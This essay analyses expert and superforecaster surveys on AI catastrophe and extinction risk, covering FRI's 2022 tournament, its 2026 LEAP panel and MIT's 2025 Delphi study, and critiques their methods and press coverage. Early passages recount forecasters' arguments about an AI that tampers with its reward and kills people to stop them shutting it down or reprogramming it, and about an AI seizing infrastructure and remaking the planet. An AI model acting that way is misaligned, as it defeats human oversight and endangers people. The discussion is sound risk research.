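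Forecasters also disagreed about whether AI would have a motive to harm people. Some saw no reason for AI to bear people ill will, and thought it would be more likely to control humans than destroy them, since humans are useful. The more worried forecasters answered that malice isn't necessary. If an AI system learned to tamper with whatever delivers its reward, it could predict that people who noticed would shut it down or reprogram it, and so would have a reason to stop them first. These forecasters added that a single careless developer might be enough to build such a system. This argument assumes a far more capable AI than the arguments about food supply or military planning do, and part of the disagreement was over whether a catastrophe on this scale would require artificial general intelligence (AGI).

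### Could it kill almost everyone else?

The sceptics' case was stronger on extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system that had killed a tenth of humanity, or even nine tenths, would still have to reach people in deserts and jungles and on small islands. One team put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, twice the number of survivors needed to avoid extinction under FRI's definition. Another team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive. That's true in the ordinary sense, but FRI would still have counted it as extinction if the tribe had fewer than 5,000 members and everyone else was dead.

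Sceptics also questioned whether an AI system would have any reason to kill everyone. If it attacked people because they might switch it off, villagers in Papua New Guinea would be no threat to it. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AI would also have no reason to exterminate. Sceptics added that long before the system reached the last villages, it would have to take over mines, chip supply chains and robot factories while several nuclear-armed states tried to stop it. This last argument assumes that people would notice in time and still have weapons the AI couldn't disable.

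Forecasters with higher estimates answered that a sufficiently advanced system might invent weapons nobody has thought of, a claim that is hard to rebut or quantify. They also argued that it might kill people without seeking them out. One team imagined an AI that lowers atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding. Another imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and a third imagined rival AI systems fighting over the future and wiping out humanity as a by-product.

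These side-effect scenarios largely avoid the argument from remote populations, because an unbreathable atmosphere would kill people in villages as well as cities, without anyone having to find them. But they require an AI that can remake the whole planet, which takes much more power than starting a nuclear war. The disagreement about extinction therefore depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes this century.

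Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. The two groups disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts saw a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters put the chance at 2% to 3%.

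In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. This raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the main results because fewer people answered.) The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times without the assumption, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists.

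### Why the debate changed so little

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% during the tournament, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap narrowed by about half in percentage points, but only the experts moved towards the other group. The superforecasters lowered their forecast slightly, even after months of hearing from people who were more worried.

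Even the experts' drop may overstate how many of them changed their minds. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could fall without anyone being persuaded. Karger thought the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much, but called the dropout a big problem for measuring change. Growing news coverage of AI safety at the time, rather than their teammates, could also have reassured some experts. FRI itself reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

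Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in their 2025 article. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after four months of exchanging arguments. In support of their explanation, the researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

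Another explanation for that pattern is that someone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially will agree with a sceptic about the next two years but disagree sharply about 2100, because the early part of an exponential curve looks nearly flat. Karger made this point in the interview when explaining why short-run questions hadn't separated the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so early results haven't favoured either side.

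In comments on Hadshar's post and the FRI announcement, participants made more mundane complaints. Several described teammates who hardly took part, or who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then. Another, who said the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, had a teammate who believed that only God could end the world. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and had mostly ended after a couple of weeks. McCluskey also could not get sceptics to look closely at why recent progress in AI might differ from earlier hype.

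Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, agreed that their quality varied enormously. He gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of a bad one, in which an expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and neither would get any further.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried better debate in a follow-up in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. Their estimates still hardly converged, with the concerned group at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Karger's team also looked for events before 2030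 that might narrow the gap, and expected the best one to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

The two camps' forecasts were close over a longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics therefore also saw a serious risk from AI, but they mostly expected any disaster to come much later, so a forecast that stops at 2100 makes them look more confident in AI's safety than they were.

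### Who the experts were

About 500 people applied to take part as experts. FRI had written to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger called the result a convenience sample of people with relevant knowledge who were willing to take part for four months. They were also younger than one might expect experts to be.

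About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the Forecasting Research Institute's full report quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the 30 or so AI experts could be higher or lower.

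This probably explains some of the gap between the groups. A panel of AI researchers with fewer ties to the movement might well have given lower figures. The percentages can't show how much lower, because some people who went to meetups were already worried about AI, while others became worried by going. Membership of this community also plausibly explains why forecasts moved so little, since someone who has discussed AI risk with friends for years has already heard most of a sceptical teammate's arguments.

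Other kinds of selection may have pushed the figures in the opposite direction. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and that they wouldn't enjoy the exercise. If they had joined, the superforecasters' median might have been even lower.

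The disagreement had less effect on how participants wanted to allocate resources. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. The one exception came when participants divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They apparently thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that AI risk was more underfunded.

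## The 2026 expert panel: from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

Four years after the tournament, FRI put its catastrophe question to a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and added a question with a far lower threshold. LEAP's members answer five or six questions about once a month, without the tournament's teams or months of debate. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The ninth survey, Wave 9, dealt with major risks and ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

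### Who sits on the panel

FRI looked for experts in four fields using citation counts, conference papers, the contributor lists of large AI models and the staff pages of policy institutes. It listed about 4,000 people, and roughly 7% completed at least one of the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts, including people recommended by other invitees: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters.

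Because so few of the invited experts took part, those who did may hold unusual views. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on the original lists. Staff of the top AI labs were less likely to respond, making up 18% of the lists but only 8% of respondents. FRI corrects for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others', which lowers the share with ties to effective altruism to 12%.

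Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting made little difference to the results of the first three surveys, which were about AI's progress, its use in science and its adoption. Ties to effective altruism seem much more likely to affect answers to a question about mass death, so that finding is only mildly reassuring for Wave 9. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the economists who agreed to take part were more interested in AI risk than those who declined.

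FRI pays experts about $167 per survey and awards prizes for good explanations and for accuracy on questions it can check. Its Wave 9 summary omits the number of respondents, but earlier surveys give a rough idea. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Both the first survey and the eighth, which closed about a week before Wave 9 opened, were answered by 264 experts and superforecasters.

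The eighth survey was also the first to repeat an earlier question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel that answered Wave 9 therefore expected somewhat more of AI than it had the summer before.

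### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 62% chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons and other military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

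A single plane crash or very expensive blackout could meet the threshold, so the 62% is not a forecast of mass death. The two most commonly expected causes, infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, can do enormous financial damage without killing many people.

Another Wave 9 question provides some evidence of how much purely financial disasters contribute to the 62%, at least for crime. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, and sees a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A single $100 billion attack would then exceed the expected total for the year, so reaching $100 billion through financial losses alone looks difficult. But the FBI's total covers only what victims in one country report, and most of the damage from a failed power grid would be lost production.

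The groups most confident that AI will cause a major harm event are also the most hopeful about AI in general. A few weeks before asking this question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years. About 70% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

This makes sense if people who expect AI to run more of the world also expect more accidents. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected less AI progress and use than the experts did on most questions. Someone who doubts that AI will drive many cars or manage many power stations in 2050 has less reason to expect it to kill 50 people at once. The 35% may reflect low expectations of what AI will do more than confidence that it will be safe.

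### A tenth of humanity, if progress is slow or rapid

For the upper threshold, FRI kept the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. It asked panelists to forecast the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave a probability of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 5% and 10%.

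FRI's summary of Wave 9 describes the two worlds in a line each. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues print the longer descriptions that panelists read in the first survey, in 2025. FRI may have adjusted the details since, but they show what the labels meant:

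| What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, and invents things like bespoke cancer cures |
| Software | Handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Outperforms or equals every human freelancer |
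| Writing | Produces respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Writes a prize-worthy novel, adapts it into a film and negotiates both contracts |
| Driving | Can't yet drive everywhere that a person can | Drives anywhere, including off-road, and is 99.9% safer than a human |
| Housework | Makes coffee and loads a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Does the dishes in any home in the world, and fixes the plumbing if it fails meanwhile |

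An ability counts only if the AI is reliable and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. The scenarios specify what AI can do but not how widely people use it, since laws or habits might limit its use.

They also stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100, so the 2% includes the risk from AI that becomes more than an assistant. In the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work). The median forecast for when they would agree, assuming they do, was 2050. Much of the 2% presumably comes from powerful systems that arrive after 2030.

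The same answers suggest that the typical expert considers the rapid scenario unlikely. In that scenario, AI overtakes the best humans by 2030, about twenty years before the median expert expects a system that meets a less demanding definition. The 10% forecast assumes the rapid scenario happens, so it is not the panel's overall estimate. FRI's summary gives no catastrophe forecast for intermediate progress, and none that doesn't assume a particular pace.

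The forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said this was because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But speed may not explain all of the difference. Forecasters who assume rapid progress may also assume conditions that would have made it possible, such as weak regulation or a race between the US and China, and those might be dangerous in themselves. FRI claims only that the two scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk.

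FRI's summary gives no catastrophe figures for superforecasters or the public. The superforecasters' figures would be especially informative. Superforecasters were more confident than the experts that AI will cause a major harm event, yet in the 2022 tournament their median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 2.13%, far below the AI experts' 12%. If the same split appeared in Wave 9, it would mean that superforecasters consider a major harm event more likely than experts do, but think such an event is much less likely to become a catastrophe.

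LEAP's experts look less worried than the tournament's AI experts, since even their rapid-progress figure is below the latter's 12%. But the two groups have different members, and effective altruists probably had more influence on the tournament's figures, so the gap is poor evidence that experts in general have become less worried.

A catastrophe here means at least 820 million deaths, so an eight-point increase in risk adds about 66 million expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the next survey, in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference is 1.15 million deaths, and if rapid progress saved that many people every year, it would take 57 years to save 66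 million. This comparison is only rough, because it leaves out every other benefit and every death beyond the minimum for a catastrophe.

The experts' median forecast also put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid, ten years more than if it is slow. This is consistent with a 10% risk of catastrophe, because a median describes the middle of the range of possible futures, and the catastrophe doesn't happen in 90% of them.

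Wave 9 also covered a kind of harm that neither threshold captures, because it need not involve deaths. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today (China and Russia).

### The dispute over a "23% chance"

The slow and rapid scenarios had already caused an argument. When FRI published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. Readers on an online forum found that FRI had asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was.

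The two can differ widely. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens, and that 10% will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, but the single most likely share is 10%. If she misreads the question as asking for her own view, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing, she will answer 20%. Each answer is reasonable under some reading of the question, and nobody knows how many panelists used each reading.

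FRI's researchers asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the votes and reward whoever predicted them. They defended the question but accepted that they had described the answers wrongly. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers also pointed out that this was one question among many, and that the paper's main findings didn't depend on it.

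This problem doesn't affect Wave 9 as FRI describes it, because panelists assume a scenario and give the probability of a catastrophe, without predicting anyone's vote. But averaging those probabilities using the old percentages as weights wouldn't give the panel's overall forecast, because the weights are predicted vote shares and date from before the panel raised its expectations of AI. For example, with 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and a guess of 5% for the middle scenario, for which FRI's summary has no figure, the weighted average would be 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% = 5.3%.

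Another complaint from the forum does bear on Wave 9. One critic thought even the slow scenario was wildly ambitious for 2030, and objected that panelists could not choose anything slower. A researcher on the project replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If readers disagree that much about what the scenario describes, two experts who both answer 2% may be imagining very different worlds.

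Events have favored the researcher's side. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on about half of eight-hour jobs, and a model can manage longer tasks when it only has to succeed half the time. In software, then, AI had come close to the slow scenario, or passed it, more than four years early. Robots still struggle with dishwashers, but the progress in software makes the 10% figure more relevant and the 2% figure less so.

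### How much of the total risk is AI's

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. FRI reports that the median expert attributes 67% of total catastrophic risk to AI. It calculated this figure by taking the median of the respondents' individual ratios, though dividing 10 by 15 gives the same result.

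The match is partly luck. Suppose three experts put the risk from AI at 5%, 10% and 12%, and the risk from any cause at 15%, 30% and 13% respectively. Their medians are the same as the real panel's, 10% and 15%, but two of the three think AI accounts for a third of the risk, so FRI's method would give 33%.

If progress is slow, the median share falls to roughly 30%. Dividing the 2% forecast for AI by that share would put the risk from all causes near 7%, and the risk from everything except AI near 5%. In the rapid case, subtracting 10% from 15% also leaves 5%. This calculation is very rough, for the reasons just given, but it suggests that experts don't expect rapid progress to make the world much safer from other dangers, for instance by producing vaccines quickly enough to stop a pandemic.

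The panelists' written explanations show that they disagreed partly over which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own and would remain so.

If a terrorist got a chatbot's help with one step in making a virus, and the virus killed a billion people, the first group would probably call that an AI catastrophe, and the second might call it a pandemic. FRI's summary uses "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others, and the chatbot case fits the looser phrase much better. Two experts could therefore agree about every danger and still report very different shares for AI.

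### Whether rules would come first

Panelists also disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before a disaster reached that scale. FRI's summary doesn't record how many panelists held this view or how large they thought the warning events would have to be.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on having enough time between the warning and the catastrophe. Panelists on both sides thought rapid progress would take that time away. A disaster in 2029 might lead to good laws in 2032. Those laws would help if dangerous systems were still ten years off, but they might be useless if the systems already existed. So the argument is strongest if progress is slow, which is also when experts see less risk.

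It could be tested with a conditional forecast, such as the chance of strict international rules within five years of an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people. The closest question in FRI's summary is whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

These dates are surprisingly early next to the forecasts of harm. A 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, with even odds that any such event comes by 2035, implies about a 31% chance by 2035. So the typical expert seems to think that a government will probably block or limit a release before AI has killed 50 people in one event. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than the mandates some panelists had in mind, but the forecasts suggest that the experts don't think governments need a disaster to act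 at all.

Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

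On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

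## The 2025 Delphi study: a million deaths or $100 billion

The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran in late 2025 fills part of the gap between LEAP's two thresholds, 50 deaths and more than 820 million. Its top level of harm, catastrophe, starts at a million deaths, but a risk could also reach that level by costing $100 billion or by doing damage that can't be counted in deaths or dollars. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, a much closer deadline than LEAP's. These odds sound more alarming than any from LEAP or the tournament, but they include catastrophes that kill far fewer than a million people.

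### The panel and its three rounds

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from North America or Europe. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies. The project's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at large companies. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

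The study's 24 categories come from an MIT catalogue of AI risks and range from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the categories they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The experts gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All but 58 completed all three rounds. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a number unchanged.

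### Five levels of harm

For each category, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
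| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The "severe" level includes both an accident that kills 200 people and a plague that kills 900,000, so readers can't tell from the answers which of the two an expert had in mind.

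A loss of $50 billion falls between the study's severe and catastrophic levels. The researchers originally started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey thought that was too low, and some risks already do more damage than that in a year. The researchers then raised the figure to $100 billion without raising the top of the severe level. One participant asked which level to choose for losses between the two. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but judged that a sixth level would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise.

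A more serious ambiguity is whether the $100 billion had to come from one event or could build up over five years. The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, was about levels of harm "over the next 5 years", and at least some commenters treated the threshold as $20 billion a year. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. A single attack that caused $100 billion in losses would be unprecedented, but the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI reported for 2025, not all of which involved AI, would add up to nearly $105 billion in five years without any growth.

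Anyone who thinks AI-related losses have already passed the threshold should put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic". Most of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks clearly didn't do this, since their average was 21%. But ten people doing so would account for about 12 of those 21 percentage points.

Another participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic, even if AI was making society as a whole much better off.

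Saeri and colleagues defend putting unlike harms on the same level. They say that comparing 24 such different risks requires a common scale, that they adapted theirs from existing ones, and that improving it would take a separate Delphi study just to agree on the levels. This is a fair defence of using the scale to rank risks, but it's less persuasive as a reason to read the percentages as forecasts of mass death, as some coverage did. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", and mentions the financial threshold only later.

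### The forecasts for 2030

The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity. "Business as usual" means organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the alternative scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Category | Raters | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
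|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system with goals of its own. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries to build AI quickly.

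The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping: redrawing the experts at random many times and recalculating the average each time. A wide interval shows that the average depends a lot on which experts answered. The intervals don't measure how likely the experts are to be wrong. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different panel might have left it out of the 18. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient reference level, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a category across it.

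A risk's average severity depends on all five severity levels, not just the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* scores the levels from 1 to 5 and weights each score by its probability. For dangerous capabilities, catastrophe contributes 0.215 × 5, or about 1.08, to the average of 3.49. The other outcomes contribute the remaining 2.41 and have a combined probability of 78.5%, so their average score is about 3.1. The same calculation for false information gives 3.2. The experts therefore thought false information was less likely than dangerous capabilities to end in catastrophe, but expected it to do slightly more harm if it didn't.

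This scoring makes a million deaths only one point worse than a few hundred, so it's a poor way to find the most likely catastrophes. AI misalignment (systems that act against human goals) is missing from the top five, even though the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the 12.8% they gave false information. So the Axios headline is wrong about at least one of its five risks.

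### What mitigations would change

Under pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by eight to ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and misalignment. All 24 categories still stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: the three with 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

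The drop may reflect the survey's design as much as the experts' views on policy. Someone who has just given one number for a world without new safeguards will naturally give a lower one for a world with them. One participant, who had lowered an answer by about five points, wondered how much bias came from shifting by such a round number. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and accept that different experts probably imagined different policies.

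Governments could achieve a risk lower than 12%. Another participant objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody accepts cheaper safety measures at a nuclear plant on the grounds that they are cost-effective.

The 12% for environmental harm is hard to take at face value. The catastrophic level for environmental damage starts at devastation across a continent, and it's difficult to see how data centres could cause that by 2030. Only 34 people rated this category, and some may have been thinking of environmental damage in general. One participant called the risk "already severe without AI".

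Vasco Grilo raised the same problem about the whole study in a comment on Slattery's (2026) announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If not, experts might simply be associating AI with existing dangers because people now use it for almost everything.

Some participants had similar doubts while filling in the survey. One gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that they die waiting for transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. It isn't obvious whether all those deaths should count as harm from the formula, or only the ones the alternative would have prevented. The survey instructions didn't settle this. The researchers also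 didn't ask for a forecast for a world without AI, so the answers can't show how much danger AI adds.

### Eighteen risks of 10% each

In the study, 18 risks each have an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15%, so the chance of at least one would be 85%.

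At the other extreme, the risks might overlap completely, with the smaller ones causing catastrophe only in futures where the largest one does too. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then equal the chance from the largest risk alone, which is 21.5% in this study.

The experts' 18 separate figures don't settle whether the probability of at least one catastrophe is high. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for that probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the figures. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), repeats the warning.

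Shared causes can greatly affect the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 20%. If each risk instead has a 30% chance when development goes badly and a 5% chance when it goes well, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 68%.

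The study's categories overlap heavily. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a virus, the attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. It could also count under competitive dynamics if a race had led the company to release the system early, and under governance failure if no regulator had stopped it. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe for much the same reason. The 85% would therefore count many of the same disasters several times.

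The 21.5% comes from the 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. The other 152 might have given lower numbers, so even this figure isn't quite a minimum for the whole panel. Michael Noetel, another of the core researchers, more cautiously put the chance of some kind of catastrophe at "at least" 10% in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). That is a safe reading of the answers, as long as "catastrophe" keeps its broad meaning.

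### How typical the averages are

Some of the coverage also confused an average probability with a share of people. According to the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. But the 21.5% is the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe resulting from such capabilities, and all of them might have thought AI could develop the capabilities.

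The average may not describe a typical expert either, because a few very worried people can pull it well above the median. That could have happened here, since Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the extremes. The researchers reply that an average preserves the whole spread of opinion across the five levels, and that they never meant it as a consensus. They have published the data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

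The format could also raise the averages because a person with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The results for AI welfare, the possible suffering of AI systems, make this a real concern. The severity scale had no column for harm to AI, and several participants said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing at all. Yet AI welfare is one of the 24 categories that stayed at 5% or more with mitigations. Uncertainty about what a question means can evidently add a few percentage points to the average probability of catastrophe, which matters much more for the categories near 5% than for those above 20%.

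Self-selection probably raised the numbers too. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other hundred or so respondents came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do, and that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities.

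All 272 experts could choose, from all 24 categories, the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, which gives a partial check on the specialists' worries. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the panel, so specialists weren't the only people worried about weapons. Power centralisation came second. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although the specialists had ranked it only 20th for severity. The answers don't show whether the rest of the panel would have put the chance of catastrophe at 21% or at 2%.

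The experts were also specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues accept that this may make their probabilities less accurate, but argue that generalists don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They also say the experts' answers are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a very loose test, since anything from 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 20%. The platform question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so its death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs and its financial threshold is twice as high.

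Neil Thompson, another core researcher, told MIT Sloan that people would treat risks of 10% as "intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. But the experts gave one number for the chance of either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If their estimates covered only deaths, the comparison would hold even if the estimates were far too high, because even a 2% chance of AI killing a million people within five years would be extraordinary. A 2% chance of $100 billion in losses, spread over five years and much of the world economy, would be far less unusual.

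## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics killing more than 100,000 people

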